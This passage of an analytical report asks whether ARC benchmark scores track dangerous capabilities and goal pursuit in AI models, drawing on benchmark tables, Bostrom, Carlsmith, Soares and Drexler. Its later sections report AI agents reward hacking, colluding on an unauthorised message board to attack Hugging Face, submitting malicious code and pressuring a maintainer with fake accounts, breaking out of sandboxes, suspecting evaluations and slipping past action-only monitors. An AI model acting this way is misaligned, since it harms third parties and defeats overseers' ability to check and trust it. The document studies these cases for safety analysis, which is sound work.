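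This perfect correlation is very weak evidence because the six models' ARC scores also rise in order of release, from 2023 to 2026. Anything that rose throughout those years, such as world population, would correlate perfectly with the scores. Two abilities can rise together because one helps the other, because the same training improves both, or because companies worked on each separately.

### Models released close together

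Comparing models of about the same age removes most of the effect of time. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. The ARC scores below come from ARC Prize, and the other scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its next model.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | solve static puzzles | 92.5% | 90.4% |
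| ARC-AGI-3 | learn unfamiliar games | 7.78% | 30.16% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | do jobs through a command line | 37.3% | 52.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operate desktop software | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve very hard mathematics problems | 83.0% | 73.2% |
| ExploitBench | turn known software flaws into attacks | 78.5% | 70% |
| SRE-Bench | work out how a program works without its source code | 55.9% | 12.5% |

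Claude Opus 5 did better on the ARC-AGI-3 games and on both tests of computer work, while GPT-5.6 Sol did better at mathematics and hacking. We would expect this if ARC-AGI-3 measured something useful for autonomy but not for finding ways to attack software. But this is only one pair of models, and ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness.

ARC-AGI-2 allows a slightly larger comparison. OpenAI's announcement gives scores for five models released between early June and early September 2026. ExploitGym, like ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.

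| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ExploitGym | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 42.4% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 30.3% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 22.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 30.4% | 55.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | 28.4% | 44.5% |

Across five models, ARC-AGI-2 scores have a rank correlation of 0.5 with ExploitGym scores and 0.3 with Terminal-Bench scores. Ranking five models at random would produce a correlation of 0.5 or higher more than one time in five. Both correlations depend on GPT-6 Astra, which came first on every test. Without it, they fall to 0 for ExploitGym and −0.4 for Terminal-Bench.

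These numbers probably understate the link. The other four models are within 3.3 points of each other on ARC-AGI-2, or about four puzzles, so luck could easily have changed their order. OpenAI also switched off its own models' safeguards for the hacking tests. It may not have been able to do the same for Anthropic's models, in which case refusals could have lowered their hacking scores. A better study would use models with ARC scores further apart, all released within the same few months and tested on the same long tasks.

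Tests of autonomous work don't always rank models in the same order either. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5 both scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Fable was ahead on Terminal-Bench, 44.5% to 19.1%, but Gemini was ahead on another programming test, DeepSWE, 73.8% to 69.9%, so an ARC score could not have predicted both results.

### One general factor

If most benchmarks measured the same underlying ability, a high score on any of them would be evidence about the rest, including tests of dangerous skills. Richard Ren and colleagues looked for such an ability in *Safetywashing* (2024) by applying principal component analysis to models' scores on common capability benchmarks. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models, and that single combination accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation.

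"Safetywashing" compared models' general capability scores with their results on benchmarks that researchers used to measure safety. Many of these benchmarks mostly tracked general capability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety, the practice named in the title. Knowledge that could help someone make weapons also increased with general capability. The study came out before any language model had done well on ARC, so it can't show how closely ARC tracks the general capability score.

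Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does include ARC in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. It gives each model one number for general capability and fits a curve to each benchmark:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a (C − D)))

C = the model's capability
D = the benchmark's difficulty
a = how sharply scores rise with capability
```

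When *a* is large, a small gain in capability takes models from failing a benchmark to nearly perfect scores. The benchmark then saturates quickly, as Epoch AI explains, and can no longer distinguish between the best models.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are both in the index, along with METR's time horizons and two hacking tests, ExploitBench and Cybench. ARC-AGI-3 is not. (The list also contains "ARC AI2", which is the unrelated quiz of school science questions.)

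Including these tests in one index does not prove that they measure one ability, because Epoch's method gives every model a single number whether or not its skills rise together. A real test would be to check whether models that do better on ARC than their overall capability predicts also do better than predicted at hacking. If they don't, ARC adds no information about hacking beyond the general score.

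Epoch also drops any model with fewer than four benchmark scores. This is sensible for its purpose but tends to exclude programs that can do only one thing, so even a strong correlation in the index would apply only to general-purpose models.

### Where the scores come apart

The Tiny Recursive Model and NVARC's solver did well on ARC, but they can't write code, so their time horizon on METR's tasks would be zero.

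Some models that did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 were also very capable elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert 12 hours, yet it scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3's games. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83% of FrontierMath's hardest problems and turned most of ExploitBench's software flaws into attacks, but scored in single digits on the games.

Prior knowledge explains part of this, because the models were trained on a great deal of text about programming and mathematics but none about the games ARC Prize had just invented.

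The testing conditions also differed. METR chooses a harness that suits each model before the main test, while ARC Prize gives every model the same one. When METR moved all its tests to new software, o3's time horizon on the current tasks changed only from 116 to 119 minutes. ARC-AGI-3 scores are far more sensitive to the harness. But the harness can't fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results, because the model still did poorly on the public games with OpenAI's own settings.

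A low ARC-AGI-3 score could therefore be falsely reassuring, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at attacking software.

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 can also be misleading. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and none met the standard it expects of an employee, although Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 and top Epoch's index.

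METR found a similar gap when it added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and human staff scored the designs. According to Faisal, METR judged none of the designs good enough to use, though the one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came close. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the standard.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. According to Faisal's summary, models could complete real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

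Part of that difference may come from how each side measures time. An employee who knows a project well might need 15 minutes for something that would take METR's outside professionals several hours. But a more than 30-fold difference is hard to explain this way alone. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its models do worse on the tasks its staff give them than on METR's original ones.

ARC-AGI-3 and METR's original tasks both have a definite end point that a computer can check. A model could improve on both by getting better at work with clear feedback, yet remain unreliable at work where nobody can say exactly what a good result would be.

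### Tests of dangerous skills

OpenAI tested o3 for dangerous skills before releasing it in April 2025. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The policy requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches the High level, which is below Critical.

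In the system card for o3, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI concluded that o3 had not reached its High threshold in biology, hacking or self-improvement. The model came closest in biology, where OpenAI thought its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The hacking tests used contest problems and simulated networks, and the self-improvement tests included reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's engineers.

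A model that scored more than 50 points higher than GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1 was still below OpenAI's thresholds for serious danger. Its ARC score would also not have indicated that biology was the area closest to the threshold.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The table compares its scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, from two months earlier. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are from ARC Prize's standard harness, and the rest are OpenAI's.

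| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | static puzzles | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | unfamiliar games | 7.78% | 62.7% |
| ExploitBench | attacks using known flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | attacks using recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench | analysing programs without source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| GeneBench Pro | biology | 32.3% | 37.1% |
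| LifeSciBench | biology | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The version of ExploitBench with recent flaws is the most informative of the hacking tests. OpenAI was concerned that older flaws, and perhaps the published attacks on them, might have been in its models' training data, so it built a new test from flaws found in the previous three months. ARC Prize keeps some puzzles hidden for much the same reason. Astra scored seven times as high as its predecessor on the new test, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test.

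ARC-AGI-2 scores barely reflected this change because GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved nearly all the puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply along with the hacking scores, but the biology scores hardly moved, and the LifeSciBench score rose by less than half a point. These biology tests measure ordinary scientific work rather than weapons development, so they are an imperfect guide to danger. Still, the results show that a model can improve greatly at unfamiliar games without becoming much better at biology.

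As well as benchmarks, OpenAI used evidence from internal and outside experts, who tested Astra without its usual safeguards. They found that it could exploit previously unknown flaws to run its own code inside well-protected web browsers, and could gain higher privileges on well-protected operating systems. The released version refuses the more advanced hacking tasks, so these findings don't show what an ordinary user could get it to do.

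Tests of dangerous skills and autonomy have their own problems. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR handled the results. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report before publication. These tests still cover the work that could cause harm, while linking an ARC score to that work requires a further argument.

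### ARC in safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks that identify which capabilities require stronger protection. They define these thresholds by the harm a model could cause or help someone cause, such as enabling a novice to make a known biological weapon. None of the thresholds is an ARC score. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains the model's Critical rating by citing hacking tests and expert assessments, and lists the ARC results separately under "abstract reasoning".

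A sudden jump in ARC scores might still be a useful early warning. The test is quick, and a jump could prompt a developer to run slower, more expensive tests of dangerous skills sooner than planned. But a developer who waited for a jump on ARC-AGI-3 would have tested GPT-5.6 Sol too late, because it could already attack known software flaws.

A fixed threshold would work even worse. A framework requiring strict safeguards for any system scoring above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 would have applied to Chen's offline competition entry as well as to GPT-6 Astra.

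## Do ARC gains track the pursuit of goals?

A higher ARC score does not show that a system is more likely to pursue goals of its own. Some theorists expect this tendency to grow as AI gets better at long, difficult tasks, and several recent models have broken rules to get their work done. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 broke rules far less often than the older, less capable Mythos 5.

### The orthogonality thesis

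Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. For example, an extremely intelligent system could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal.

Bostrom argues that intelligence would not necessarily lead such a system to see counting sand as pointless. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, which is roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence. Similarly, a system could plan very well without understanding morality, or understand it without caring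 about it.

The orthogonality thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid and could modify itself would not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

If the thesis is right, nobody can deduce a system's goals from how efficiently it learns, though the training that raises ARC scores might tend to produce certain goals.

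The thesis also explains why a score can matter for danger without revealing any goals. Bostrom points out that a more intelligent agent has more resources of thought to devote to whatever it wants. In simplified form:

```
risk = P(harmful goal) × P(serious harm | harmful goal)
```

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of having a harmful goal and, if it has one, would succeed in causing serious harm one time in 1,000. The risk of serious harm is then 1 in 100,000. If its successor is equally likely to have a harmful goal but would succeed one time in ten, the risk rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000.

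### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with harmless goals can still be harmful. The drives he expects in advanced systems include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. For example, a system whose only goal was to solve a mathematics problem could work faster with more computers, and could not finish if somebody turned it off. It would therefore have a reason to get more computers and to stay switched on, even though nobody had given it either aim.

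Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He avoids the word "drive", since people file their tax returns to avoid trouble and not because they have an urge to. A system could similarly protect itself without any fear of death. He discusses five such aims and gives exceptions to each:

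| Aim | Why it helps with most goals | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can keep working towards its goal | Exact copies of the agent could do the work instead |
| Keeping the same final goals | Its future self will work towards what it wants now | Changing a goal would persuade others to trust it |
| Better thinking | It makes better decisions | It can get reliable expert advice |
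| Better technology | It can do more with what it has | Development would cost more than it was worth |
| More resources | It can use them for almost anything | Competitors have already taken them |

Even a modest goal could lead a system to seek unlimited resources. Bostrom imagines a system that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could keep using more resources to recheck the count, becoming slightly surer each time. It would do this only if the extra checks had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do.

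This argument does connect capability with propensity. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising when an intermediate aim would help them. If power would serve a system's final goal, making the system more capable could therefore make it more likely to seek power, even though that goal stays the same.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) turns these ideas into an argument with six premises about the period up to 2070. Each premise assumes that the ones before it are true.

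1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and cause enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion.
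5. This will continue until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith focuses on power because a system that seeks it would resist attempts to correct the problem, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

ARC is mainly relevant to Carlsmith's first premise. By advanced capabilities, Carlsmith means outperforming the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. ARC tests none of these. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans to achieve an objective. GPT-6 Astra did this in ARC-AGI-3.

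Strategic awareness requires much broader knowledge. A system with strategic awareness can predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it gained more computing power or resisted being turned off, and it uses these predictions in its plans. Carlsmith says that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could plan but lacked strategic awareness because it knew only about the Go board. A program that understood only ARC-AGI-3's games would lack it too. A language model like GPT-6 Astra was trained on a great deal of text about computers and people, but it doesn't need this knowledge to play the games.

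*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adapts these premises and adds situational awareness, which a system has if it knows that it is an AI and can tell whether it is in training or in use. ARC does not measure situational awareness either.

Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65%, and the whole argument about 5%. The other five premises therefore had a combined probability of about 8%, assuming the first was true:

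```
0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 0.08
```

If ARC results had made him certain of the first premise, and he had changed nothing else, his overall estimate would have risen only from 5% to 8%. Most of his doubt was about what people would build, how hard it would be to control, and whether they could correct their mistakes. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

### Soares on long tasks and wanting

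Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that the ability to complete long tasks and the tendency to want things are more or less the same. He defined wanting only by behaviour, so a system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples, for example, if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in.

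He reasoned that nobody can plan a long project completely in advance, because the world is too unpredictable. For example, if a biologist will run ten experiments, each with four possible results, a complete plan would have to cover 4<sup>10</sup> sequences of results, or more than a million. It's much easier to run one experiment, think about the result and decide what to do next. A system that works this way needs to keep returning to its original goal, since one that picked a new goal after every setback would rarely finish anything.

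Soares also argued that the target might not be the one the developers intended. People evolved desires for things like food and friendship because these helped them leave many descendants, but they later invented contraception. An AI system might likewise do well in training by pursuing something that merely correlated with success. If people then tried to shut it down, it could treat them as another obstacle.

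ARC-AGI-3 rewards the kind of persistence that Soares described. By his definition, GPT-6 Astra wants to win, at least while it is playing.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this kind of wanting is too weak to support arguments about catastrophe, which depend on goals that people can't easily change. A model that is good at finding ways to achieve one outcome may be just as good at achieving a different one when its user changes the request. Another commenter pointed out that a chess program can plan many moves ahead but will do nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board.

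Researchers could use ARC-AGI-3 to test whether a model is pursuing a goal or just following instructions. They could ask it to win a game, then tell it halfway through to lose or stop. If it changed course immediately, it would probably just be following instructions. Continuing to try to win would be a more worrying sign of goal pursuit. The ordinary ARC score would not measure this, because a model that lost as instructed would score low.

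Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but for a different reason. A system that earns high rewards in many kinds of training might come to want the reward itself, or something that usually came with it. If so, how developers train a system matters more than the length of the tasks it can do. Another participant imagined training an AI on a six-month project by having a person rate each hour's work. The AI might learn to take steps the person approved of, without caring how the project turned out.

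Soares's claim about persistence is convincing, but it's close to being true by definition, as he acknowledged. His claim that the target will differ from the intended one matters more for risk, but ARC can't test it, because a model pursuing some other aim would simply get a worse score.

### Drexler on bounded services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could get everything they want from advanced AI by using many separate services, each with a limited task, instead of building an agent that has large, lasting goals. A translation system's only goal is to translate the sentence it is given, however intelligent it becomes. Acquiring more computers or protecting itself from being replaced next year would not help it translate that sentence.

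Drexler argues from the orthogonality thesis that if almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a very intelligent system can have a small goal that it finishes in a few seconds. He points out that instrumental convergence applies to a wide range of goals, but only those with no clear limit in scope or time. He thinks nearly all practical tasks have such limits.

Bostrom's paperclip example is an obvious difficulty, since making 32 paperclips also sounds like a limited task. Drexler can reply that developers normally train systems to finish quickly and with few resources. A system that spent a week checking its paperclips would do badly under that training, which could also discourage planning outside the task.

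The solvers that can only turn one grid into another fit this description almost perfectly. They also show that a program can improve greatly at a hard reasoning test without acquiring wider aims.

But companies have also built general-purpose agents, which can now finish tasks that take a person a working week. Carlsmith accepts that many tasks don't need planning or strategic awareness, but thinks people will often want systems with both because such systems are useful. In 2023 Drexler himself acknowledged that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected. He added that a model that can imitate many kinds of people could also imitate a power-seeking agent.

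A service can also be dangerous if its task is too broad. Drexler gives the example of a system with internet access whose objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall, then spread false news or crash a power grid to bring the price down. His argument shows that highly capable systems can be safe to use, but not that people will choose to build only safe ones.

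### Chollet's views on risk

Chollet has long rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI would improve itself faster and faster until it far surpassed people. On his website he describes his 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, as a reply to "a profound misunderstanding" of intelligence and of how self-improving systems behave. He argues there that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so a better brain alone would not be enough.

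Chollet does accept that systems can improve themselves. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he says that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but that improving one part usually makes another part the bottleneck. He gives the example of science, where he had argued in a 2012 essay that progress had been roughly linear even though resources had grown exponentially.

Bottlenecks might slow an AI down, but they would not necessarily stop it before it became dangerous. Carlsmith also says he relies less than some writers on self-improvement or a sudden jump in ability, so his argument could succeed even if Chollet is right that there will be no intelligence explosion.

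Chollet has been more worried about what people will do with AI than about AI itself. His 2018 essay *What Worries Me About AI* is about companies manipulating their users. He sums up its advice as giving AI to users "as a tool to gain greater agency over their circumstances". He has also described intelligence as a tool for turning information into useful models, not as something dangerous in itself.

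This partly agrees with the orthogonality thesis, since people choose what a tool is used for. But Bostrom argues that if intelligence brings no goals of its own, it does not bring good ones either, so developers who accidentally gave a system a bad goal could not rely on its intelligence to fix the mistake.

In 2024, Mindscape's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* reported Chollet's view that large language models would never be truly intelligent, though other kinds of AI might be. Even if he was right, his view offers limited reassurance, because a language model could be dangerous without being intelligent by his definition, as GPT-5.6 Sol's skill at hacking suggests.

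In its September 2026 analysis of GPT-6 Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize said it was looking for ways to test whether AI can repeatedly improve itself. This is consistent with Chollet's earlier position, because he had always accepted that self-improvement was real. The analysis did not discuss whether self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion.

### What models have done

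Some of the clearest early evidence about propensity came from OpenAI's o3. METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that o3 sometimes cheated on its tests by reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as interfering with the scoring instead of doing the work. o3 did this in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of its runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks.

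o3 attempted both sets of tasks, so a difference in general ability can't explain the gap. METR noted that o3 could see exactly how the research tasks were scored, but usually not how the others were. The research tasks may also have been harder to complete honestly. When METR asked about this kind of behaviour, o3 answered that it was not what the user wanted.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

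That motive fits Christiano's suggestion that models may come to want reward, or something close to it. It also looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the agents gained access and information that could help them with their task. But the findings do not show that the agents had a goal that would have outlasted the evaluation, or that they wanted power for its own sake.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. The model had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards against hacking, so the test does not show how often ordinary users would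 see such behaviour.

The institute then replayed the scenario, and Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when the institute asked it separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. This resembles Bostrom's point that a system can understand a moral fact without acting on it, though the model may also have reasoned differently during a task.

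All three cases involve outcomes nobody asked for, but the behaviour seems to have come from tasks people had set. The cases are better evidence that models will sometimes break rules to succeed than that models have long-term plans of their own.

### Does misbehaviour rise with capability?

The incidents became more serious as models became more capable, from o3 in 2025 to the agents of 2026. Newer models may not have been more inclined to break rules, because an older model such as GPT-4o might have had the same inclination but lacked the skill to break into anything. Harmful behaviour requires both inclination and skill, so a weak model's clean record is little evidence that it lacked the inclination.

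A better method is to give several models the same opportunity and count how often each one takes it. Anthropic did this with a deliberately weakened sandbox, and Help Net Security reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The figures are the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

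| Model | Scenarios with unsanctioned use |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5 but broke the limits about one-thirteenth as often. Anthropic announced it together with Claude Fable 5.2, which leads ARC-AGI-3 on ARC Prize's standard harness. The comparison covers only three models from one company on one test, but it is enough to disprove the claim that this kind of goal pursuit always rises with capability.

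However, Mythos 5.2 may have behaved well because it thought Anthropic was testing it. It voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

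A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the same 96% applied to Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, and the model broke the rules only when it did not suspect a test. All of its violations would then come from the remaining 4% of scenarios:

```
0.031 / 0.04 ≈ 0.78
```

It would have broken the limits in 78% of the scenarios where it suspected nothing, twice the overall rate for Mythos 5. If its suspicions made no difference, the rate would be 3.1% whether or not it suspected anything. The overall rate alone isn't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

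Two other results make the worst case less likely. Opus 5.5 had almost the same low rate as Mythos 5.2, although it apparently voiced suspicion less often. Mythos 5 behaved the same when the UK institute told it that its target was real, so its willingness to attack did not seem to depend much on whether it thought the situation was real. Neither result is conclusive, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and Mythos 5.2 may respond to its suspicions differently from Mythos 5.

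The fall in the rate probably reflects some real improvement, but the model may behave worse in situations that clearly appear unmonitored. A better test would compare its behaviour in simulated scenarios with records of its ordinary work, which is less likely to look like an evaluation.

The December report also found that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. This measures ability, because the testers had asked the models to escape. Models can therefore become better at avoiding detection while trying to break out less often. Even a much lower rate of violations may not make them safer overall. If each violation by a newer model did 20 times as much damage, total damage would rise despite a thirteenfold drop in frequency.

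### GPT-6 Astra and its sandbox

ARC Prize's observation that GPT-6 Astra showed no sign of trying to leave its sandbox is reassuring, but only slightly. ARC Prize mentions it in a footnote and does not give the number of runs or explain how closely it looked. A model that broke out in 3.1% of runs, the rate at which Mythos 5.2 broke the limits in Anthropic's test, would still have a better than even chance of completing 20 runs without an incident:

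```
(1 − 0.031)^20 ≈ 0.53
```

Astra also had little to gain by leaving, because everything it needed to solve a game was on the screen. OpenAI's agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation was scored, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player can see when it has completed a level.

To learn about propensity, testers would have to give a model a game it could win only by breaking the rules and see whether it gave up.
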